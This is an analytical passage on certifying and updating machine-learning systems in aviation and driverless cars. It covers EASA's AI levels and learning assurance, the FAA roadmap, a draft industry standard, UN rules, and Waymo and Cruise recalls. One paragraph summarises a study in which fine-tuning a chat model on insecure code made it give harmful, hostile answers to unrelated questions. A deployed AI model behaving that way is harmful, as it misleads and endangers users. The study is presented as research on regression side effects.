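As of December 2026, neither the European nor the American aviation regulator has finished its rules for certifying learned systems. Both want manufacturers to start with tasks in which a mistake would do limited harm. For cars, a United Nations forum voted in June 2026 for rules on approving driverless vehicles, but they have not yet taken legal effect. The drafters accept that no developer can list every possible failure. They ask for evidence that the developer chose its data carefully, trained and tested the model in a controlled way, and will keep monitoring its performance.

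### Europe's four levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the European Union, classifies AI by how it shares work with people. EASA (2026) described the scheme in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. The examples below are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | sorting engine data for later study |
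| 1 | assists a person | showing a pilot where the runway is |
| 2 | acts or decides under a person's oversight | flying the approach while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | operates with little or no human intervention at the time | landing an aircraft that nobody is watching |

EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the output, because a higher level does not always mean more danger. A Level 1 aid could cause a crash by showing a pilot the runway in the wrong place, while a Level 3 drone over an empty field may endanger nobody.

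The second issue of EASA's AI concept paper, from March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. The proposed third issue, dated 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August and described it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap (EASA, 2026).

A concept paper is only guidance, so EASA is writing formal rules separately. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" that also responds to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not answered them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to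 particular fields of aviation.

Manufacturers do not have to wait for either proposal. EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying the first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. In October 2024, the head of its AI programme said the framework would allow the first certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work mentions no such certification, though it lists documents and research rather than individual approvals.

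### Learning assurance step by step

Learning assurance is planned evidence that the data, training and resulting model meet their requirements. EASA developed the idea in a joint study with the Swiss start-up Daedalean. The study proposed the first guidelines of this kind, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. Daedalean's test case was a landing aid in which a camera films the ground ahead, a neural network marks the corners of the runway in each image, and ordinary geometry is used to calculate the aircraft's position from those corners.

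For such a system, a developer would work through roughly these steps:

1. Decide how accurate the position has to be, and turn that into a limit on the network's error. Define the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is approved to work, such as daylight, paved runways and a maximum distance.
2. Collect images that cover those conditions, label the runway corners, and check the labels. Divide the images into one set for training, one for tuning, and one for the final test, which the training team must not use.
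3. Choose the type of network, the measure of error and the target score before training starts.
4. Train the network, then measure its errors on the final test set. Add glare, blur and dirt on the lens to see how quickly its performance degrades.
5. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and repeat the tests there.
6. Install it with the camera and the rest of the system, test the whole in flight, and have people outside the training team review the data and results.
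7. Monitor it in service for errors and for conditions that the training images did not cover.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because the developer verifies the network twice, once after training and once after conversion. The second check should catch any change in behaviour that the conversion causes.

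If a camera spreads 4,000 pixels over 60 degrees, a 100-foot-wide runway is about 63 pixels across from one nautical mile away, and misjudging its width by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 97 feet. From three nautical miles, the runway is about 21 pixels across, and the same mistake changes the estimate by about 870 feet. The error grows with the square of the distance, so a claim of one-pixel accuracy means little without a limit on range.

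Defining the domain is harder still. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that learning assurance depends on this definition but that developers have no further guidance on writing it, and proposes a method. A developer can easily list daylight and paved runways, but it may not occur to anyone to mention a runway with fresh tyre marks over its painted threshold, or a straight road beside the airfield that looks like a second runway.

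### How far the landing aid got

Suppose the landing aid's developer describes the domain by five conditions (distance, light, visibility, runway surface and approach angle) and divides each into four ranges. That gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing that the network misjudges fewer than 1 image in 1,000 takes 3,000 independent images without an error. Showing this separately for every combination takes about 3 million images.

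The developer could instead make the claim for the domain as a whole, which needs only 3,000 images, but an average error rate can hide failures concentrated in one combination. If all the combinations were equally common, a network that failed every time in one of them and never in the others would have an overall error rate of 1 in 1,024. It would meet the target, even though a pilot would get a wrong answer on every approach in that combination.

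The other difficulty is that errors in successive images are not independent. The network processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and each is nearly identical to the last, so whatever causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the next. A filter that ignores isolated mistakes therefore gives much less protection than it would if errors were independent. In that case, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per image would give ten wrong answers in a row a probability of 10⁻³⁰. For the same reason, engineers learn much less from 10,000 frames of one approach than from single frames of 10,000 approaches.

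Daedalean also did joint research with the FAA that included flight tests of the landing guidance. Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reported that the research should help shape certification requirements. The company had now offered regulators a development process, an argument about data, and flight tests. EASA made learning assurance the core of its guidance, but neither study was an application for a certificate, and neither led to approval for pilots to rely on the landing aid. Nobody had settled how to show that the images represent every approach the system will encounter, or how much credit to give a filter when several errors occur in a row.

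Regulators can more easily approve a system when the computer produces something they can inspect. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance already use risk models derived from machine learning. Developers can check each output of the related ACAS Xu neural networks against the original tables, but no such table exists for networks that process runway images.

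### The FAA's approach

The FAA's July 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing methods and sets no requirements. The agency argues that its main rule on aircraft equipment can stay. The rule requires a system to perform its intended function and the manufacturer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level, and neither requirement depends on how the system works inside. The FAA thinks the guidance on how to comply is inadequate, because it calls for engineers to trace each low-level requirement to a higher one. The agency also states, on its *Technical Discipline* page about machine learning research, that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

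One possible replacement, which the FAA is exploring with NASA, is to argue for three properties:

- Intent: the stated requirements describe what people actually need the system to do.
- Correctness: the system does what the requirements state, in the conditions it can be expected to meet.
- Innocuity: anything else the system does is harmless.

Flight tests can support a claim of correctness for the landing aid. Proving innocuity would require showing, for instance, that the network never reports a runway where there is a road. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge, with good reason, since proving it means ruling out failures that no one has listed.

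The roadmap calls frozen models "learned" systems and models that keep learning "learning" systems. A developer of a learned system has to show that each retrained version is safe before releasing it. For a learning system, the evidence would have to cover the learning process. The FAA gives learning systems a low priority and suggests that they may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification. It expected assurance methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years, and thought learning systems would remain a research question for more than three years.

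In the meantime, the FAA wants to gain experience where accidents would do the least harm, and it recommends starting with minor functions, experimental aircraft and small drones. For each project, the FAA and the applicant work out the criteria in an issue paper, and the final special conditions record the result for later applicants to use.

The FAA and EASA also describe the relationship between AI and the crew differently. EASA's guidance includes "human-AI teaming". The FAA objects to describing software as if it were a person, and states that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to make the kinds of mistakes a person would, and may be unclear about who is responsible. The FAA says the designer and maintainer are responsible unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere.

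The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on machine learning by the end of 2024, followed in early 2026 by papers recording settled policy for particular uses. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed nothing, and the FAA does not appear to have issued either the statement or the memo. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US government's transport library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. Its research ended in September 2024, so it may not reflect what the agency's engineers now know.

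### An industry standard with a ceiling

American and European regulators often accept an industry standard, such as DO-178C for software, as a way to comply with their rules. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee to write one for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two organizations to an FAA meeting, described the seventh draft.

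The draft applies the new process only to the "machine learning constituent", which includes the model and the processing of its data. The rest of the aircraft follows existing standards. The first issue covers only models that developers train in advance on labelled examples. It excludes learning in service and leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue.

The new standard also limits how much can depend on the model. According to The Air Current, aviation has five development assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. Developers cannot use the standard for anything above Level C, the level for major failure conditions.

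A designer can still use a learned part in a more dangerous role by adding a back-up. Existing guidance allows a function whose failure could be catastrophic to be built from two independent parts, one at Level A and the other at Level C, so a verified monitor could serve as the Level A part alongside the network. The ceiling therefore gives designers a strong reason to use run-time assurance, where the critical claim is that the two parts are independent.

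The presentation describes a model, once installed, as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds. A "correct" landing aid may therefore give some wrong answers, as long as it gives no more than its requirements allow. That is reasonable, and engineers accept the same from a radio altimeter. But a radio altimeter's errors follow known physics, while a network's error rate is little help in predicting which conditions will cause errors.

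Progress has been slow. The first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. An earlier article, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, called it AS6983, using SAE's prefix for a standard. The document now has the prefix ARP, which SAE uses for a recommended practice.

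| Document | Scope | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | guidance, extended to Level 3 | comments closed 12 August |
| EASA proposal 2025-07 | formal specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | comments closed in March; replies pending in September |
| FAA roadmap | plan for developing methods | first version, July 2024; planned memos apparently not issued |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | models trained in advance, up to assurance Level C | draft; target 31 December |

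Manufacturers have reasons to want this settled. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point to jobs that conventional engineering cannot readily do, such as seeing in poor visibility. A company that wants to sell the same helicopter model in both markets would also prefer to prepare one set of evidence.

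### Two ways to approve a car

In the United States, a 1966 law requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards and to attach a label saying so. No official approves a new car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys and tests some cars, and it can require a recall. The long-standing standards cover features such as brakes, lamps and crash protection, but not how well software drives.

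A company can add an automated driving system to a compliant car without asking the federal government to approve the system. Some states require their own permits, and since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. But nobody has to find the design acceptable before the public uses it, as the Civil Aeronautics Administration did for the 707.

European countries use type approval, which is much closer to aviation's method. The manufacturer submits a type of vehicle to a national authority, a testing organisation examines it, and the authority approves the type. Production checks then make sure that later cars match. Under a UN treaty from March 1958, six months before the 707 was certified, participating countries recognise one another's approvals of systems and parts. The EU added its own rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first limiting production to small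 series.

Type approval requires someone outside the company to examine the design first, which seems safer, but the best evidence about driverless cars, Waymo's 271 million miles, comes from the United States, which did not require federal approval. Companies were free to gain experience on American roads and regulators could learn from it, while the people on those roads bore the risk. Waymo's record suggests that these people mostly benefited, though companies with weaker systems had the same freedom.

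### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for regulations on fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations of this kind. The new UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules. The manufacturer must show that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

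It does this mainly through a safety case and a safety management system, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. A safety case is a structured argument. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car gives way at pedestrian crossings, divide that into claims about seeing people, predicting their movements and braking in time, and attach evidence to each. A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that it was done. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that these procedures must cover the system's whole life, and that manufacturers must use credible simulation, track and road tests, and monitor the cars after sale.

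The towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix is a useful test of these requirements.

| Evidence | What an assessor can learn | Why it might have missed the pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | whether the argument covers the known hazards | nobody had thought of a vehicle towed backwards at an angle |
| Audit of safety management | whether the company looks for new hazards and acts on them | a careful search can still miss a rare case |
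| Simulation, track and road tests | how the car behaves in the chosen situations | nobody had chosen that one |
| Monitoring in service | what goes wrong on the road | the first collision has to happen |

Monitoring was the most likely to reveal the problem, and in Phoenix it led Waymo to find the cause and change the software. It suits hazards that do little damage when they first appear. The audit matters because it covers whether an engineer hears about the collision, how soon, and who can stop the fleet.

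The vote did not put Regulation 185 into force. Under the 1958 treaty, governments have six months from the UN's notification to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. That period cannot end before late December 2026. A country can also decline to apply a regulation that takes effect elsewhere, under a treaty provision quoted in the notice from the United Nations (2026).

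The forum adopted parallel rules under a separate 1998 treaty, which includes countries that do not use the UN's type approval, such as the United States. Those rules have no effect in a country until it writes them into its own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An American company could therefore need a safety case to sell a driverless car in Germany but certify the same car itself in the United States.

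### Compared with 1957

Like the Civil Aeronautics Board with SR-422, the people writing these rules issue early editions and expect to revise them. When the UN forum considered the drafts in March 2026, the carmakers' international association welcomed them as the "ADS certification basis", borrowing aviation's term. Three months later the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, responded to the vote in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

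The forum has revised rules in this way before. Its regulation on automated lane-keeping, which took effect in 2021, at first allowed a car to drive itself on motorways only up to 60 kilometres per hour. In 2022 the forum voted to raise the limit to 130. A collision at 130 involves nearly five times as much energy as one at 60, so the lower limit provided early experience at speeds where crashes would do less harm.

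Besides writing new rules, regulators need to revise old ones, as they did with Part 4b in the 1950s. UN experts have screened existing vehicle regulations for requirements that assume a human driver, and by June 2026 they had submitted 92 amendments to 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

EASA and the FAA also use special conditions much as the regulator did for the 707. These conditions must provide safety equivalent to that of existing rules, which is fairly easy to judge when the novelty is a more powerful engine. Equivalence is harder to judge for a neural network that finds runways, because an engineer must first decide whether to compare it with a radio landing system, a pilot's eyesight, or an error rate that nobody has yet measured for either in the same conditions.

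The largest difference is how much experience the rule writers have had to draw on. SR-422 could go through three editions in two years because several manufacturers were testing turbine aircraft at once. The aviation committee on machine learning has worked for seven years without publishing its standard, partly because few developers have certification results to give it. The standard's cap at Level C is sensible, but it means early experience will come from systems whose failures matter little, so engineers will learn how to run the process before they learn whether it keeps a critical system safe.

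### Does good process make a safe system?

Most of the evidence under these rules is about how a developer worked. Supporters can argue that this is the best available substitute for a list of failures. A developer cannot test a system on every image, but an auditor can check whether the test images were used for training, whether anyone photographed runways in the rain, and who corrected the labels. Mistakes in this work cause many different failures, and an auditor can find the mistakes without predicting any of the failures.

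De Havilland's misleading fatigue test supports this view. An auditor with no special knowledge of fatigue could have asked what had happened to the Comet specimen before the test began. Learning assurance requires the developer to answer the same kind of question by recording where the data came from and how it was used.

Sceptics can reply that such rules check a company's paperwork more than its system's behaviour. A company can follow every step and still train a network that mistakes a road for a runway. Companies can also get good at passing audits. The 707-300's tailplane had met the fail-safe rule on paper before the Lusaka crash.

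The value of an audit depends on how often unsafe systems would pass it. If 95 percent of safe systems and 60 percent of unsafe ones would pass, an authority that initially thought a system equally likely to be safe or unsafe would be only 61 percent confident that it was safe after it passed. If a stricter audit passed the same share of safe systems but only 10 percent of unsafe ones, the authority's confidence would rise to about 90 percent. Nobody has measured these rates for learning assurance or for the UN's safety cases, and no one could until regulators have approved a fair number of systems and monitored them in service.

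Direct evidence of behaviour has limits too. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry executive named Damush says Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a system that detects other traffic. Even if the company had used these encounters only for testing, and the system had missed nothing, they would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about 1 in 5,700. Because the company used them for training, they are weaker evidence than that.

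The sceptics are right that process evidence alone cannot show that a system is safe, but their objection is strongest against rules that require no checks after approval. A safety case can include predictions, such as how often the monitor will take over or how often the network will miss a runway, and service records can later disprove them. If a manufacturer predicts one takeover per 1,000 hours and the fleet averages five, the authority knows that the argument in the safety case was mistaken, even if every takeover succeeded and nobody was hurt.

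## Updating a fleet that runs one model

When service records show that a safety argument was wrong, someone has to change the aircraft or cars already in use. Boeing enlarged the 707's fin and improved its rudder, and the changes took months to reach the fleet. A driverless-car company can send new software to thousands of cars in days, but it then has to show that the update has not broken something that used to work.

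### How a repair can cause a new fault

A taller fin steadies the tail, but it also adds weight and drag, puts more load on the rear fuselage and catches more crosswind. An engineer can list these effects from the drawings and be confident that the change won't affect the brakes. Such lists are sometimes incomplete. When Boeing stiffened the 707-300's tailplane with a steel skin, the skin passed extra load into the chord that cracked before the Lusaka crash. But engineers can calculate how load travels through metal, and a fatigue test would probably have exposed the problem.

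Correcting one of a neural network's answers can move others, because they share weights. A toy model with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose a car scores each nearby object and brakes if the score is above 3.5:

score = a × mismatch + b × closeness

Mismatch is the difference between the direction a vehicle travels and the direction it faces. Both weights, a and b, start at 1. A pickup being towed backwards scores 3, and the car fails to brake for it, so the developer retrains the model to score it 4. The smallest change to the weights that does this, measured by the sum of squared changes, raises a to 1.4 and b to 1.2.

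| Object | Mismatch | Closeness | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | now brakes, correctly |
| Parked car beside the lane | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | now brakes for no reason |
| Turning car far ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | still does not brake |

The parked car has nothing to do with towing, but its score depends on a weight that the repair changed. If the developer had included parked cars in the new training data, the retrained program could have had a = 1.5 and b = 1, which gets all three right. Adding examples in this way only protects the cases somebody thought to include.

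An average score can hide this kind of damage. If the old version of a network makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 test cases and the new one makes 800, the score has improved, but the new version may have corrected 600 old mistakes and made 400 new ones. Engineers call these new mistakes regressions, and they have to compare the two versions case by case to count them.

An experiment on a language model suggests how far the side effects can reach. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples explained that the insecure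 code was for a security class. The 20 percent can't be used as an estimate for a car, because the researchers trained a chat model on bad examples, whereas a fleet update would repair a fault in a driving network. But a tester who checked only the model's programming would have missed the change in its other answers.

A software release dated 20 August 2025 caused a regression in Waymo's cars on the road. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predicted what other road users meant to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly register itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing, according to Waymo's own filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo does not specify whether the change involved retraining a network. A test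 that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would have missed the fault.

### The same fault in every car

A common-mode failure is one fault that affects many units at once because they share a design or a model. Metal fatigue cracks do not usually become dangerous across a whole fleet at the same time, because aircraft of one type fly different numbers of hours and their metal varies. After the Lusaka crash, inspectors found cracks in only about 7 percent of the aircraft with the same tailplane, so most owners still had time to act.

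Every copy of a model has the same faults from the day it is installed, and one road closure can trigger a fault in many cars on the same night. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Twelve happened on two dates, five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

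The cars can also share a back-up. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions a power cut during which Waymo cars stopped at intersections. Waymo later explained that the cars had been sending requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and that a spike in requests had caused delays. The staff would have responded quickly if only a few cars had sent requests.

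Aircraft can have common-mode faults too, especially in software. Every Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the type in March 2019, three days after the second crash, and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

Faults are easier to diagnose and contain when every car runs the same software. Engineers can replay one car's recorded sensor data through that software to reproduce a mistake, and whatever they learn applies to every car. They can also restrict the whole fleet almost at once. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove in. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its cars from places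 and times with a high risk of such floods. Repairing the fault took longer, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

### Three recalls

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and remedy it. For driverless cars, the remedy is generally a software update.

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Waymo, freeway works, 2026 |
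|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | pulled over after a collision when it should have stayed still | drove on before a school bus had finished loading | drove at speed into construction zones |
| Vehicles | 950 | 3,067 | 3,871 |
| Remedy | new collision-detection software | new software, so that staying stopped for a bus takes priority | better recognition of works, lower speed, more help from remote staff |
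| Time | driverless fleet paused after 24 days | 56 days from first known event to last car updated | 79 days from first listed event to last car updated |
| Recurrence | unknown; driverless service never resumed | further incidents after the update | further incidents after the update |

A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact and therefore pulled the car over. After spending three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations, the company estimated that this might happen again once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

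Nobody could have confirmed by driving that Cruise had fixed such a rare fault. Showing that it now occurred less than once in 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a recurrence, more than Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026. Cruise could say that its new software would have kept the car still on 2 October. Any fix had to do that, but this result covers only one collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so Cruise never tested the new software in driverless service.

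Waymo found the school-bus fault by noticing that its cars were passing buses more often. On 30 October 2025 it decided on an urgent update outside its normal schedule, which it installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. No one was hurt. The Austin school district counted five incidents that November after an earlier update, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the new software, but that does not explain the later incidents. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had been adequate, and most of the incidents under review had happened after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

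The freeway fault came back twice. After the April incidents, in which cars drove past signs closing the ramps, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had improved their response to closures. In May, cars got into closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated its software from 16 June, and returned to the freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the next recall, reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. That recall covers 4,488 cars, including a newer generation of vehicles, so the June update may not have failed in all eleven cases. At the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

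### Three ways to approve a change

Part 21, the FAA's certification procedures, classifies changes to an aircraft's design as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and the manufacturer can get it approved by a simplified route. All other changes are major. Under the rule on changed products, which the FAA rewrote in 2000, an aircraft with a major change should by default meet the latest requirements rather than those of its original certificate. The manufacturer may keep to older rules if the change is not "significant", or for any part of the aircraft that the change does not affect. A change is significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval are no longer valid.

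These tests are hard to apply to a retrained network. It has the same number of weights in the same layers, so its configuration is unchanged and, on one reading, the change is not significant. But the original approval assumed that the test results described the installed network, and after retraining they describe a different one. The rule's allowance for unaffected parts is its most useful provision for an aircraft maker, who need not retest the galley after changing the fin. Nobody can identify a part of a network that retraining did not affect. A designer can still use the allowance for everything outside the network, such as a separate monitor, provided the monitor does not rely on the network's output.

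For cars under UN type approval, Regulation No. 156 has governed software updates since January 2021. An authority audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything an authority has approved, and keep a record of the assessment. If it does, the manufacturer must seek an extended or new approval. Identification numbers link software versions to approvals, so an inspector can check what a car is running. This is good record-keeping, but it depends on the manufacturer correctly judging what an update affects. In the school-bus case, an engineer could reasonably have described the August release as a change to prediction without thinking of buses. The regulation also requires a car to return to its earlier software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails to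 install, but it has no equivalent requirement for an update that installs correctly and makes the car drive badly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a method for approving changes in advance that was designed with learned systems in mind. Normally a manufacturer needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the data and tests it will use for each, and assesses the risks. If a later change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another review. A company whose software looks for bleeding in brain scans might get permission to retrain it for a new make of scanner,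 but not to extend it to tumours.

The FDA's approach suits retraining best, because the regulator sees the pass mark before anyone knows what the new network will score. It helps less with unexpected faults. In July 2025, Waymo's engineers could not have written a plan for the school-bus fault that their August release would introduce, but they could have promised to test every new release against stopped buses.

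### A change plan worked through

Suppose a company runs 3,000 driverless cars, each covering 1,000 miles a week, and wants permission to retrain the network that predicts other vehicles' movements. All the figures below are invented. The company and the regulator agree to this plan before retraining starts:

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | new training examples; the same sensors, network design, cities and speed limits |
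| Test set | 3,000 simulated cases in each of 100 kinds of encounter, hidden from the training team, plus every past incident |
| Acceptance limits | no more than one unsafe response in any kind of encounter, and none in the past incidents |
| Staged release | 30 cars for one week, then 300 for five weeks, then all |
| Rollback | return to the old version, with added operating limits, after one serious new failure |

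The acceptance limit allows some unsafe responses because a limit of zero would usually reject even a very good network. A network that goes wrong once in 100,000 cases would make three mistakes on average over 300,000 cases, and its chance of making none is e⁻³, or 5 percent. If the plan allows one mistake in each kind of encounter, the same network passes about 96 percent of the time, but the guarantee is weaker. One mistake in 3,000 cases supports a claim that the network makes fewer than about 1 mistake in 630 encounters of that kind, compared with 1 in 1,000 if it makes none.

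The plan should also limit how many times the company can submit a network for testing. A network just bad enough in one kind of encounter to fail the test 95 percent of the time will pass by luck the other 5 percent. If the company keeps retraining such networks and submitting them, it is more likely than not that one will have passed after 14 attempts. Using new test cases for each attempt would stop the training team from fitting the network to the old ones, but it would not prevent a bad network from passing by luck.

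The staged release comes next. Suppose the new version has a regression that the tests missed and that occurs once in 500,000 miles. It probably won't occur in the 30,000 miles that the 30 cars drive in their week. The 300 cars drive 1.5 million miles in five weeks, which gives a 95 percent chance of at least one occurrence. If the company had updated all 3,000 cars at once, it could have expected six occurrences in the first week. A regression that occurs once in 10 million miles has only a 14 percent chance of appearing during the two stages, and would then occur about every three weeks across the full fleet. Some developers also don't want to wait five weeks between versions, and a company that cuts the 300-car stage to one week has a 45 percent chance of seeing the more common fault before full release.

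Rolling back to the old version also brings back the fault that prompted the retraining. If that fault was a failure to recognise towed vehicles, the company needs to combine the rollback with a restriction, such as a slower speed near any vehicle whose movement does not match its orientation. The company must also keep the old software compatible with its current maps and sensors, and practise switching back to it.

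### Does fleet-wide modification transfer?

The 707's method transfers well as a way of limiting harm. Waymo restricted its fleet within a day of the flood and again after the May freeway incidents, and none of its three faults caused a reported injury. The record on removing faults is much weaker, since two of the three recalls in the table were followed by more incidents of the same outward kind. Waymo's low overall crash rate is a fair point in its defence, but it is little evidence about the risk to workers in a closed lane. The method needs at least four conditions to work on a learned controller.

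Regulators need to hear about failures that do no damage. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first school-bus event on 22 September 2025, but NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason for opening an investigation on 17 October. The federal order on driverless cars covers crashes, so it does not cover driving past a bus without hitting anyone. The same gap appeared with Cruise, where NHTSA was working from two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Reporting also has to be candid. California's regulator found that Cruise had not disclosed the pull-over manoeuvre when the two met the day after the collision.

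Investigators then need to trace the cause, because the same failure can have several causes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. The November update may have completely fixed the original fault without preventing this failure. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem and expected the final accident report to take 12 to 24 months. A developer on a four-week schedule would release 13 to 26 versions in that time, so it must keep the old software and its logs for the investigators.

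After a repair, the retest has to cover more than the fault that was fixed. Waymo's freeway repairs seem to have addressed only the latest way its cars had entered closed lanes, first by ignoring ramp signs and later by driving through gaps between cones. A wider test would start from the outcome to be prevented, a car among roadworkers, and vary everything that might lead to it, such as missing cones, a police car blocking a lane, or a closure that begins halfway round a bend. It would also rerun all the ordinary driving that the previous version handled well, to catch regressions.

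Someone outside the company also needs the power to stop the fleet. In October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, two days before the company paused its service nationally (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). On 11 November 2026 the DMV issued a narrower order barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the fault (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo continued on ordinary streets and chose to leave freeways in other states as well. The Austin school district, which had no power to stop the fleet, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined.

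All of these changes were easier because Waymo owns every car it recalled. It had no other owners to notify, and no one else could postpone the update. The airlines that flew the 707 could put off a Boeing service bulletin until a regulator made it mandatory, and a company that sells driverless cars to the public will have the same problem with its customers.

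## Independent checking and proposals to approve general-purpose AI

California's regulator could order Waymo off the freeways because it was independent of Waymo. Aviation regulators depend much more on the companies they oversee. Most of the people who check an airliner's design against the FAA's rules are employed by the manufacturer. The FAA authorises them to make findings on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed how badly delegation can fail. Lawmakers and AI companies are now proposing checks for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for almost any task, such as those behind chatbots. They must also decide who does the checking and who pays for it.

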